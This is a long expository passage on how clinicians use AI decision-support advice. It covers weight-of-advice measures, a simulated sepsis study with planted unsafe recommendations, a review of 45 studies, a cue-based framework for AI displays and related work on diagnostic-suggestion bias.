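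Negative values show that the advice may have pushed the doctor the other way. Some researchers lose this information by ignoring the signs. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute differences, so the doctor who moved from 500 to 550 would get a weight of 0.2, the same as one who moved to 450. It also lowers any value above 1 to 1. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* keeps only the 97% of cases where the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice.

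The average weight people give to advice can conceal what individuals did. Studies typically report a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, which notes that people may not be averaging. Everyone might move 30% of the way toward the advice, or three in ten people might adopt it completely while the rest ignore it, and the mean would be the same. The second pattern would be far more alarming if the advice were a dangerous dose.

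Even when the weight is well defined, it doesn't measure the doctor's confidence or reasons. A doctor who stays at 500 scores 0, even if the advice made them doubtful enough to decide to examine the patient again in 20 minutes. A move from 500 to 400 could mean that the doctor deferred to the program, or that they went back to the chart and found a sign of fluid in the lungs.

### The Imperial College simulation

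Researchers at Imperial College London studied reliance on AI advice about sepsis in a simulated intensive care ward (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six patients, for a total of 228 trials. Each patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine, with a vital signs monitor and a paper chart nearby. A member of the research team played the nurse and gave only standard answers.

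The physicians assessed each patient, then prescribed fluid and noradrenaline (norepinephrine) for the next hour. They rated their confidence and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the physicians answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. This question separated doses they merely disagreed with from doses they considered a threat to the patient.

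The researchers wrote the supposed AI's recommendations themselves, but told the physicians that the system had done well on past data and had not yet been tested prospectively. Each physician received safe advice for four patients, including the first, and unsafe advice for two. Unsafe advice meant an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaky heart valves. Other doctors who piloted the cases agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

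| Result | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Physician wanted senior help after seeing the advice | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 80 ml/h | 40 ml/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The paper's abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, but only the 92% includes trials in which the physician asked for senior help without stopping the doses. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the unsafe advice, which is plausible but untested. If those trials are not counted as rejections, the rate for unsafe recommendations is 83%, compared with 29% for safe ones. Physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, and in about six of those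 trials they did not ask for help.

It is harder to say whether physicians under-relied on the AI when they stopped 29% of its safe recommendations. "Safe" meant only that the doses were not extreme, and nobody knows the best dose for these patients. The physicians' own first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. A physician who stopped a safe recommendation may have had a better plan.

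In 105 trials (46%), physicians changed at least one dose after seeing the advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although physicians were nearly three times as likely to stop the unsafe ones. A physician can refuse to let a machine give a dose and still move their own prescription towards that dose. The same weight also produces a bigger change when the advice is further from the physician's initial dose. With a weight of 0.2, a physician would change the vasopressor dose by 0.01 if the advice were 0.05 away, but by 0.08 if it were 0.40 away.

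Festor and colleagues suggest that unsafe advice had less influence because it was far from normal practice. This explanation fits the changes in fluid but not those in vasopressors, which were larger after unsafe advice. The lack of a significant difference in the weight given to advice also does not prove that the weights were equal.

Weight of advice does not capture whether a physician also asks for senior help. Physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). In one scenario, the unsafe advice shifted vasopressor doses in the group as a whole, but no shift was apparent among physicians who wanted no help. The physicians most influenced by the advice tended to be the ones who asked for a second opinion, so moving towards a dangerous dose does not necessarily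 mean that a physician has simply accepted the advice.

Each physician had two unsafe trials. In one of them, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the physician not to stop the AI. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and let the unsafe doses proceed. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward.

The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, or moments when the eyes hold still on one place. Physicians made 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe. Nearly all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, not a significant difference. Physicians also did not look back more at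 the patient's chart or the monitor after unsafe advice.

The gaze data do not support the hope that doctors will find flaws in an explanation and so reject bad advice, but they are only weak evidence against it. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference, and the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, so physicians who had just examined the patient may have recognised them as wrong without needing to check anything. They might have rechecked the chart if the error had been subtler.

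How much the physicians looked at an explanation did not predict how far the advice changed their prescriptions. It was also unrelated to how useful they rated that type of explanation. Overall, they rated the explanations fairly useful, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Mixed results across 45 studies

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI support, each with at least 30 decision-makers, to learn why AI sometimes improves clinicians' decisions and sometimes does not. The studies' findings conflict on several basic questions.

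| Question | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Who improves more with AI? | Experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts in six, experts in two |
| Do experts follow AI advice less often? | Yes in five, no clear relationship in five |
| Do explanations improve performance? | Yes in five, no effect in six, worse performance in two |
| Do explanations increase trust and similar attitudes? | Yes in four, a decrease in three, no effect in three |

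Wrong advice had a more consistent effect, lowering performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it. Clinicians still agreed with wrong advice less often than with correct advice, so they could partly tell the two apart.

Jackson and colleagues explain much of the disagreement using the idea of appropriate trust, which means trusting an AI only as far as its performance warrants. If a doctor is right in 30% of the cases where they and the AI disagree on a yes-or-no diagnosis, always switching to the AI's answer raises accuracy in those cases to 70%. If the doctor is right in 70% of them, always switching lowers it to 30%. Being more willing to follow advice can therefore help a novice but harm an expert, even with the same program. Explanations can have opposite effects for a similar reason. In two studies they made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice, but in three they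 did more harm when the AI was wrong.

This account is plausible, but few of the studies collected enough information to test it. Only five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together. A study that measures only accuracy and finds no improvement cannot show whether clinicians rejected good advice or accepted bad advice.

There is also little evidence on decisions like those in sepsis. Thirty-six of the studies concerned diagnosis and only three prescribing. Two measured reliance by the weight of advice. Twelve used simulated AI, and just two took place in real clinical settings. Only one tracked how clinicians' decisions with AI changed over time, although people may well change how much they rely on a program as they see it succeed and fail.

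### What the reliance model explains well

The reliance model works best when a program gives one recommendation and someone can later check whether it was right. In such cases, the model explains why an accurate program may bring no benefit, since clinicians can reject its good advice, accept its errors or do both. A hospital can also test how often staff would accept a dangerous recommendation before it installs a system.

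The model is harder to apply to language models, programs that converse in ordinary text. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later trial on patient care tasks found a modest improvement. Physicians in the first study evidently did not use some good advice. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a conversation may contain no single piece of advice to count. A language model's output may support two diagnoses without favouring either, or a doctor may accept the argument it presents but reject the conclusion.

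A sepsis plan is also hard to score because it has several parts. A doctor may take the AI's advice on fluids but change its advice on vasopressors, and a record of whether the doctor followed the plan would have to count this as a yes or a no. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that critical care physicians adapted weak recommendations in this way, and they urged researchers to also measure such partial changes.

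## What it means for a cue to act independently

Simple measures of reliance miss some kinds of influence, such as partial changes to a treatment plan. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues give a broader account by treating an AI display as a collection of cues, each of which can influence a decision on its own.

A cue could be called independent if it influences a doctor who rejects the AI's advice, or if researchers can measure its effect separately from that of other cues. Even then, the size of its effect may depend on what else is on the screen.

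### The framework's claim

Sivaraman and colleagues present their framework as a small but significant expansion of the accept-or-reject model.

| | Accept-or-reject model | Cue framework |
|---|---|---|
| What a display contains | A recommendation, perhaps with an explanation | One or more cues, which may include a recommendation |
| What the doctor does with it | Accepts the recommendation or keeps to their own judgment | Uses any of the cues at any stage of reasoning |
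| When an item is useful | When it helps the doctor accept good advice and reject bad advice | When it moves the doctor's thinking towards a decision |

The doctor can also change the cues by using the display. In the interactive version, each plan Richard Sullivan's doctor selects produces a new cue.

The framework's test of usefulness does not show whether a cue improves decisions. A misleading cue can also move a doctor quickly towards a decision, so doctors may find a cue useful even when it makes their decisions worse. Sivaraman and colleagues left it to later experiments to measure whether their cues improved decisions.

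The framework also predicts that cues will have "open-ended but consistent patterns of influence". A risk score need not push doctors towards any particular treatment, but it should tend to prompt the same kinds of thinking in different doctors. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that designers first choose the influence they want and then select cues that tend to produce it, an approach that would depend on this consistency.

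### Three meanings of "independently"

A cue could act independently in three senses:

- Influence without acceptance: the cue changes the doctor's reasoning or decision even if the doctor does not accept the AI's advice, or if there is no advice.
- Separable effect: researchers can measure what the cue does by changing it and keeping everything else the same.
- Constant effect: the cue has the same effect whatever else the display shows.

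The accept-or-reject model allows for little influence without acceptance, so the framework disagrees with it most directly on this point. A separable effect is a weaker requirement. Even a recommendation that doctors either adopt or ignore meets it, since researchers can show the recommendation to some doctors and hide it from others.

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar isolated single clinical cues by giving 47 doctors, medical students and other clinicians 24 short cases each, half of them with one added detail. One case described a 22-year-old man with five days of fever, cough and muscle pain, who most probably had a respiratory infection. In the other version, he had also returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, which brings malaria to mind. Both versions offered the same four diagnoses.

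Across the cases, adding the detail raised the share of participants who chose the diagnosis it suggested from 2.0% to 27.8%. A careful doctor would test a feverish traveller for malaria anyway, but participants only had to choose the most probable diagnosis.

This is a clear, separable effect, but it may not be constant. Malaria was on the list of answers in both versions, so the researchers measured the travel detail's effect when participants could already see the word "malaria". Doctors who had to think of malaria unprompted might have responded more weakly or more strongly.

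### Two cues on Richard's display

A cue can have the first two kinds of independence without the third, as in this invented example. Suppose researchers randomly assign physicians who are treating Richard to one of four displays. Some displays list diuretics among the options, some flag his rising need for oxygen, and none recommends anything. The table shows the share of physicians who then give diuretics.

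| Display | If the effects add | If the cues interact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 20% | 20% |
| Plan mention only | 40% | 40% |
| Flagged finding only | 30% | 30% |
| Both cues | 50% | 80% |

Alone, the plan mention raises the share of physicians who give diuretics by 20 percentage points, and the flag raises it by 10. If the effects add, both cues together raise the share from the 20% baseline to 20 + 20 + 10 = 50%. If the share is 80%, the extra 30 points are the interaction. This could happen if the flag gives physicians a reason to act and the plan mention reminds them of something they can do.

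In the second column, the plan mention influences clinicians without being accepted, because it contains no advice to accept. Its effect is also separable, because the researchers can add the mention to a display and change nothing else. But the mention adds 20 points without a flag and 50 points with one, so no single number describes its effect.

An interaction can also be negative. If both cues together gave 40%, the flag would add nothing once the display mentioned diuretics.

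Whether the two cues interact can also depend on the scale. In odds, the plan mention multiplies the starting value of 0.25 by 2.67 and the flag multiplies it by 1.71. If neither changed the other's multiplier, both together would give odds of 1.14, or 53%. No interaction therefore means a result of 50% if the effects are added in percentage points, or 53% if they are multiplied in odds. A result of 80% is an interaction on either scale.

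Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. With 100 physicians for each display and the percentages in the first column, researchers could estimate the average effect of the plan mention with a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The margin for the interaction would be about 18 points, so they could easily miss a modest interaction.

Agarwal and colleagues used this kind of two-by-two design in their radiology experiment. The radiologists saw chest X-rays alone, with the AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray. Unlike the AI's estimates, the history improved the radiologists' assessments on average.

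*Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on an experiment with the same two kinds of information, reports a strong interaction. Without AI, clinical history brought radiologists closest to a fully informed benchmark in the cases where it was most valuable. When they also saw the AI's predictions, they instead moved further from the benchmark in those same cases.

It is rational to rely less on the history when the AI makes the information from the image more precise. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as the added precision could justify. The radiologists also engaged less with the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction, which suggests that the AI drew their attention away from the history.

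### Testing eight cues

Every cue that researchers can switch on or off doubles the number of possible displays. Two cues give four displays and eight cues give 256. Sivaraman and colleagues worked with eight types of cue, and their 25 physicians made 100 decisions in total, so the study could not have covered every combination. Some cues have more than two states. If one of the eight is a risk score that can be absent, moderate or extreme, the total rises to 384.

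They suggest that future experiments use removal tests, in which researchers start with a full display and take cues away. Removing each of eight cues in turn requires only nine versions, including the full one. A hospital could learn from this what it might lose by dropping a cue from its present display, but it is a poor way to work out how much of the display's overall effect comes from each cue.

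In the invented example with the interaction, removing the plan mention lowers the share from 80% to 30%, a loss of 50 points. Removing the flag lowers it from 80% to 40%, a loss of 40. These losses sum to 90 points, which overstates the 60-point rise from the two cues together. Adding each cue separately to an empty display understates that rise, because the gains sum to only 30 points.

Researchers can make the cues' effects add up to the total by removing the cues one after another until none is left, but the effect credited to each cue then depends on the order. The mention of the plan accounts for 50 of the 60 points if they remove it first and 20 if they remove it last.

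Removing a cue can also hide its effect completely. Suppose either cue is enough to make physicians think of diuretics, so that 40% give them whether they see one cue or both. Removing just one cue then changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter in a removal test.

A fractional design is another way to save effort. Researchers test only some of the combinations of cues, chosen so that each cue appears equally often with and without each of the others. The drawback is that they cannot tell some effects apart.

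Suppose researchers add a third cue, a risk score, that has no effect. They test four of the eight possible displays: each cue alone, and all three together. With the interaction from the earlier example, the results are 40% for the plan mention, 30% for the flag, 20% for the risk score and 80% for all three. The two displays with the risk score average 50%, and the two without it average 35%. The score appears to add 15 points because, in these four displays, it is present exactly when the other two cues are both present or both absent.

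Larger designs avoid this mistake. With eight cues, 16 well-chosen displays are enough to separate each cue's average effect from every two-cue interaction, but not enough to separate all 28 of those interactions from one another. That takes 64 displays, and researchers must still assume that there are no three-cue interactions.

### Some cues require others

These designs assume that researchers can switch each cue on and off independently, but a display cannot show Richard's risk of death with diuretics without naming diuretics. This is partly why Sivaraman and colleagues had to combine cues in their displays.

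The same problem affects cues about how often other doctors chose a plan, whether most of them agreed on one, and which plan comes out best. If these three cues and the previous one all require a named plan, only 136 of the 256 combinations are possible. Critics could fairly ask how a cue that never appears alone can have an individual influence.

Researchers can measure a cue's independent effect by comparing a display that includes the cue with the same display without it. Suppose 20% of physicians give diuretics when the display does not name them, 40% when it does, and 55% when it also shows a lower risk of death with diuretics. The risk estimate adds 15 percentage points to the effect of naming the treatment. Researchers who compared only the first and last displays would attribute all 35 points to the risk estimate, more than twice its actual effect.

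Recommendations need the same check. If a display recommends diuretics and more physicians give them, some may be following the advice, while others may have needed only a reminder that diuretics were an option. A display that names diuretics without recommending them would help separate these explanations.

This answer still supports the claim that a cue's effect is separable, but not the claim that it is constant. To calculate the interaction between a plan mention and its risk estimate, researchers would need a display that shows the estimate without mentioning the plan. No such display is possible, so the question of whether the two effects add has no answer for such pairs.

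### A suggested diagnosis changes how doctors read the findings

Another objection is that if a suggested diagnosis changes what doctors see in a patient, its influence is mixed with that of every finding they read afterwards. *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features* argues that research in medical education has often assumed instead that doctors evaluate signs largely independently of the diagnosis they are considering.

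*On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* used head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, each showing a key sign of the disease. Although the sign was clearly visible, describing it in words raised diagnostic accuracy by about 20% for both medical students and experts. Both groups also reported more of the signs when the researchers suggested the correct diagnosis.

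A wrong suggestion can do harm in the same way. LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001), in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy*, and LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman (2002), in *Believing is seeing*, studied how a suggested diagnosis affects which signs people identify and how they interpret them. A wrong suggestion can lead medical trainees to misinterpret even a sign in front of them.

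The suggestion need not be convincing to have an effect. LeBlanc's earlier thesis, *The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis* (1996), found that novices who had a diagnosis in mind reported more of its features, however strongly they believed in it. A display that names a condition without endorsing it might therefore change what an inexperienced doctor sees.

Ambiguous signs are not the whole explanation either. In Hannah and Brooks's (2006) laboratory version of the task, people first judged how likely an item was to belong to a suggested category and then classified it. The suggestion biased them substantially, even though the items were unambiguous, the rules were explicit and nobody was in a hurry.

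Experts are susceptible too. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) gave expert and novice radiologists difficult films of patients who were normal or had bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. They paired the films with invented histories suggesting one or the other. The histories changed the radiologists' diagnoses and also their ratings of the features on the films.

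Decision psychologists call a related effect predecisional information distortion. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) defines it as evaluating new information in a way that favours the leading option. *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer, 2014) calls it a robust finding in human judgment and notes that Kostopoulou and colleagues had recently established and measured it in physicians.

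Researchers typically measure this distortion by giving people one piece of information at a time and asking which option each piece supports. They then compare the answers with those of people who have no favourite. Suppose doctors without a favourite rate a cough as neutral between pneumonia and heart failure, at 0 on a scale where positive numbers favour pneumonia. If doctors who already lean towards pneumonia rate it +2, the distortion is 2.

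Nurek and Kostopoulou point out that this score cannot show whether the doctors exaggerated the support for pneumonia or played down the support for heart failure. Later researchers introduced separate scales to distinguish the two, and Nurek and Kostopoulou examined whether those scales change how doctors evaluate the evidence.

A display suggesting that Richard has too much fluid could distort his doctor's reading of his rising oxygen requirement in the same way. The suggestion would then influence the decision partly by changing the cue weight of a finding the AI did not supply.

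Some suggestions have no measurable effect. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* describes three online experiments in which physicians received lists of possible diagnoses early in a case, intended to counter overconfidence. Physicians who received a list did not differ significantly from those who received none. Their initial certainty mattered more. Those who were very certain asked for less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their diagnosis less often.

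A list of several diagnoses may influence physicians less than a single suggestion does, because the list does not direct their attention to one disease. But the researchers saw some evidence that a list containing the most likely diagnosis validated what physicians already thought.

Defenders of the framework can accept nearly all of this. Researchers can still isolate a suggestion's effect by showing it to some doctors and not to others, then comparing their decisions. That effect includes any change in how the doctors read the findings. A suggestion can also influence a doctor who doesn't accept it, if the doctor rejects the suggested diagnosis but has noticed a sign because of it.

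The harder problem is that a cue's effects may not be as consistent as predicted. Designers could accept effects that vary in size, but a cue that helps on one display may not help on others. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a clinical study of AI explanations, found that people did better when the explanation and the AI's advice were both correct or both incorrect. When the advice was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. A correct explanation can therefore help or harm the patient depending on the advice beside it, much as the AI's predictions reversed the benefit of clinical history in the radiology experiment.

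The framework could still be right that such an explanation consistently prompts doctors to agree. The framework would then predict how doctors respond, but the effect on patients would depend on the rest of the display.

### Why two experiments on explanations disagreed

Sivaraman and colleagues use the framework to reconcile two experiments that seem to contradict each other. Both compared feature-based explanations, which show which parts of the case contributed to the AI's answer, with example-based explanations, which show one or more other cases for comparison. People did better with examples in the first experiment and with features in the second.

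The first is by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people, most with a background in machine learning, to judge either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a biography described. Participants judged 16 cases alone, then again with the AI's answers, half with each type of explanation. The AI was wrong in six of the 16 cases.

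The feature-based explanations were bar charts or highlighted words. The example-based explanations showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

In the second experiment, by Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024), 220 physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists. Half of the design used feature-based explanations, which put boxes around the important regions of the image. The other half used example-based explanations, which showed one typical X-ray of the diagnosis the AI proposed.

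The table gives the share of correct final answers. The figures for the first experiment combine both of its tasks.

| Experiment | AI's answer | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Right | 88% | 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrong | 21% | 44% |
| Chest X-rays | Right | 93% | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | Wrong | 24% | 26% |

The results hardly conflict when they are split by whether the AI was right or wrong. The advantage of examples in the first experiment came entirely from cases where the AI was wrong. The advantage of features in the second came from cases where the AI was right, and the small difference in cases where it was wrong was not significant.

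Sivaraman and colleagues argue that the explanations differed in the cues they contained. The examples in the first experiment showed whether the AI had been right about similar cases, while the single X-ray in the second did not. They also say that the first experiment's feature-based explanations gave every feature equal visual weight, while the boxes in the second directed physicians to one part of the image.

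The data support the point about examples. When the AI was wrong about the case at hand, Chen and colleagues' participants gave the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions if it had also been wrong about both examples, in five of 22 if it had been right about one, and in nine of 33 if it had been right about both. Many participants also said they distrusted the AI after seeing its mistakes.

These counts show only correlations, because the researchers did not choose at random which examples to show. It is also unclear which part of the explanation helped. A participant might have noticed that the AI was unreliable or followed the true answers to the examples, so what Sivaraman and colleagues treat as one additional cue could be two.

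In the first experiment, features and words did not have equal visual weight. Longer bars marked the features that contributed more to the AI's answer, and darker highlights marked the most influential words. The highlights directed attention so strongly that one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading the text. The important difference may be whether an explanation directs attention to something useful. Expert radiologists drew the boxes on the X-rays, while an algorithm chose the words and sometimes picked ones that participants found meaningless.

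The experiments also differed in who took part. Everyone in the X-ray experiment was a physician, whereas Chen and colleagues chose tasks that required no special training and did not recruit experts. Sivaraman and colleagues reply that expertise cannot be the only cause, because both experiments included people with varying levels of it. But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* mentions a 2026 dermatology paper on the "divergent impacts" of AI explanations on clinicians and lay people, which makes the difference in participants harder to dismiss.

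The share of wrong advice is a less likely explanation. It was 37.5% in the first experiment and 25% in the second, which used X-rays. If it had also been 37.5% in the second, and physicians had responded to right and wrong advice as they did before, they would still have answered more accurately with boxes (about 67% correct) than with examples (about 63%).

Researchers could test the framework's explanation with a two-by-two design. They would keep the X-rays, the advice and the example the same, and vary only whether the display draws a box and whether it tells physicians if the AI got the example right. If Sivaraman and colleagues are right, showing the AI's past mistakes should help physicians reject wrong advice. Researchers could also see whether a box strengthens or weakens that benefit.

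## Where cue influence and reliance on advice should differ

If AI cues influence doctors in ways that reliance on advice cannot explain, the two accounts should predict different results in some experiments. Dual-process theory and the RPD model suggest six such predictions, all derived for this reference. Neither Evans and Stanovich nor Klein and colleagues proposed them, and neither theory was built for AI displays. The predictions also assume that an item on a screen can prompt recognition or reflection much as a bedside finding does, which may be wrong.

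Sivaraman and colleagues published their sepsis study before these predictions were made, and several of the predictions resemble what its physicians did. The study can therefore illustrate the predictions but not independently test them.

### A pure reliance account

A pure reliance account holds that a display affects a decision only through the advice it gives:

final decision = first judgment + w × (advice − first judgment), with w between 0 and 1

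Here w is the weight of advice. On this account, a display without advice does not change the decision. Advice can only move a decision closer to what it recommends, and a doctor who gives it no weight makes the same decision they would have made without the AI.

Few researchers would defend such a strict account, and some of the best evidence against it comes from experiments on advice. It is still a useful comparison because it makes definite predictions.

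### 1. Naming an option adds it to the doctor's thinking

Suppose a display lists fluids, no change and diuretics as options for Richard Sullivan, without recommending any. Some doctors will probably consider diuretics because they are listed, mainly doctors who have not yet found a plan they think will work.

In the RPD model, recognition brings to mind a typical action and often a backup. Klein and colleagues call this ordered set an action queue. During the rescue on the highway overpass, the commander thought first of the harness and then of the strap, and after that he had to think of something new. An expert stops searching once an action seems workable, so a word on the screen can supply an action missing from the expert's queue only before that point.

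Dual-process theory leads to a similar prediction. Type 1 processing runs whenever its trigger appears, so a doctor who reads "diuretics" will recall something about them whether or not anyone recommends them. Working out whether they would suit Richard takes Type 2 processing, which relies on working memory. Working memory holds only about four chunks of information, as Sánchez notes, so a doctor already weighing several plans may have no room for another.

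The two theories predict the same main effect but differ slightly on timing. In RPD, the search ends when an action seems workable, whereas in default-interventionist dual-process theory, reflection is less likely once an answer feels right. If a doctor has a workable plan but feels uneasy about it, RPD predicts that they will ignore an extra option from the AI, while dual-process theory predicts that they might take it up.

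If AI cues affected doctors only through reliance on advice, the list would have no effect, because it contains no advice. The prediction that cues influence what doctors consider would be wrong if doctors who saw a neutral list considered diuretics no more often than those who saw no list. The claim about timing would be wrong if the list worked as well after doctors had found a workable plan as before. To test these predictions, researchers would need to record what doctors considered as well as what they chose, and use an option that many doctors overlook.

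A randomised trial with primary care physicians, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, comes close to testing this. According to Medical Economics (2025), the physicians could keep an existing plan or switch to a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID). The existing plan was a surgery referral for hip osteoarthritis in one scenario and an opioid refill for low-back pain in the other. Physicians who saw two to four suitable NSAIDs were more likely to switch than those who saw only one, and nearly twice as likely in the opioid scenario.

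A physician choosing at random would also switch more often with a longer list, half the time with one alternative and four-fifths of the time with four. The researchers think random choice is an unlikely explanation, partly because they excluded people who finished too fast or failed attention checks. They also presented every alternative as appropriate, so the trial did not test the effect of listing options without endorsing them.

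The physicians also had a plan before they saw the alternatives, which should have limited the effect if the claim about timing is right. But the extra options made the most difference in the opioid scenario, where an alert had suggested reconsidering that plan. Options may matter most when something has prompted physicians to reconsider, although the two scenarios differed in other ways too.

### 2. Surprising cues change more than confirming ones

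One commander in the fireground study aimed his hoses at what seemed to be the source of a fire in a plastics factory. Water on the true source would have whitened the smoke within a minute. The smoke did not change, so he decided that the main fire must be deeper in the building.

In the RPD model, experts reassess the situation when a cue violates an expectancy, and may then choose a different action. They keep their plan when the cue fits. A flag that contradicts a doctor's view of Richard should therefore change the plan more often than one that confirms it.

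Dual-process theory only partly supports the idea that surprising flags have a special effect. In the hybrid version, reflection starts when a person detects a conflict between answers. In the default-interventionist version, a doctor whose first answer feels right may not reflect at all, and doctors also tend to interpret new evidence in favour of the diagnosis they already prefer. If surprising flags had no special effect, that would be stronger evidence against RPD than against dual-process theory.

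On a pure reliance account, neither flag should have any effect. On a looser account, a surprising flag could imply advice further from the doctor's plan. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments. People gave less weight to advice that was very near their own estimate or very far from it, but the absolute size of their adjustment kept growing with distance. A surprising flag might therefore lead to a larger dose change just because it implies a dose further from the doctor's plan.

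Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same flag to two groups of doctors who start with the same plan for Richard. The case summary would lead only one group to expect a high oxygen requirement. Any advice implied by the flag would then be equally far from both groups' plans, but the flag would surprise only one group.

Even a perfectly rational doctor can respond more to surprising evidence. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that Richard has too much fluid. A finding that is three times as likely if he does raises the probability to 92%, while one that is three times as likely if he doesn't lowers it to 57%. The findings are equally strong, but the first changes the probability by 12 points and the second by 23.

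Beyond this change in probability, RPD predicts that the surprised doctor will look for a different explanation of the case. The prediction would fail if doctors rethought what kind of case they had just as often after a confirming flag as after an equally strong contradicting one.

### 3. A cue can push a decision away from what the AI implies

Suppose the display flags Richard's high need for oxygen, which seems to be a reason to remove fluid. His doctor was already leaning towards diuretics. The flag prompts the doctor to check Richard's latest chest X-ray, which shows a new pneumonia that could explain the need for oxygen, and the doctor decides against diuretics. The flag influenced the decision, but in the opposite direction from what it seemed to support. Sivaraman and colleagues describe physicians who gave more fluid after seeing a flag that seemed to be a reason not to.

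RPD explains how this could happen. The cue prompts the doctor to reassess the patient, and the action then follows from the doctor's revised view of what is wrong. In dual-process terms, Type 2 reasoning overrides the response the flag first suggested. Both theories allow for movement away from the AI, but neither predicts how often it will happen, and dual-process theory gives little indication of when.

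A pure reliance account rules out movement away from advice, because a weight between 0 and 1 can only move a decision towards the advice or leave it unchanged. Yet advice researchers have observed such movement. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who saw advice before forming an opinion with people who made their own estimate first. Those who saw the advice first gave fewer final estimates close to it. Differences in confidence in the advice helped explain this, and those who saw it first were also more likely to judge it unfavourably.

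So movement away from the AI is not enough to show that a cue works differently from advice. Doctors might simply doubt the AI. In that case the rest of the chart should matter little, whereas it should matter a great deal if the flag prompts them to reassess.

Researchers could test this with two versions of Richard's chart, only one of which contains the X-ray showing pneumonia. They would randomly assign doctors to see the flag or not. The prediction would fail if the flag did not make doctors less likely to give diuretics when the chart included the X-ray. It would also lose support if the flag had the same effect without the X-ray. Researchers would have to compare groups rather than individuals, because some doctors will move away from any advice by chance.

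### 4. A cue can change confidence and leave the decision alone

A doctor plans to give 500 ml of fluid but thinks anything from 250 to 750 ml could be right. The AI also suggests 500 ml. The doctor still gives 500 ml, but now thinks the right amount is between 400 and 600 ml, so waits longer before checking the patient again. Neither the weight of advice nor a record of the dose would show this influence.

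Both theories predict effects like this. In dual-process theory, a cue that makes an answer feel more right can make someone stop checking sooner without changing their answer. In RPD, deciding whether to look for more information is part of the skill. One fire commander abandoned his inspection of the scene as soon as he saw flames coming through a factory wall, because he already knew where to aim the hoses. Another went to inspect a fire in a restaurant's lower basement without a hose crew, then lost time climbing back up to fetch one.

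Schultze and colleagues found that advice could make people more confident in their final estimates even when they gave it zero weight, and more so when it was closer to their first estimate. This conflicts with a pure reliance account, on which a doctor who gives advice no weight is unaffected by it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* argues that research has defined heeding advice too narrowly by concentrating on people's single best guess. It separates changes in the best guess from changes in the probabilities people give to all the possible answers.

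Advice can also affect how much information people gather. *Seeking advice* reports three experiments in which people could collect as many opinions as they liked before revising an estimate. They collected more when the advice was far from their own view. Rader and colleagues also found that people who saw advice before forming an opinion were more likely to search for additional cues.

These experiments refute the pure reliance account even for ordinary advice. They also make the fourth prediction less distinctive, since a broader theory of advice would predict the same thing. Experiments still need to test whether a cue that gives no advice, such as a middling risk score, also changes confidence or information-gathering.

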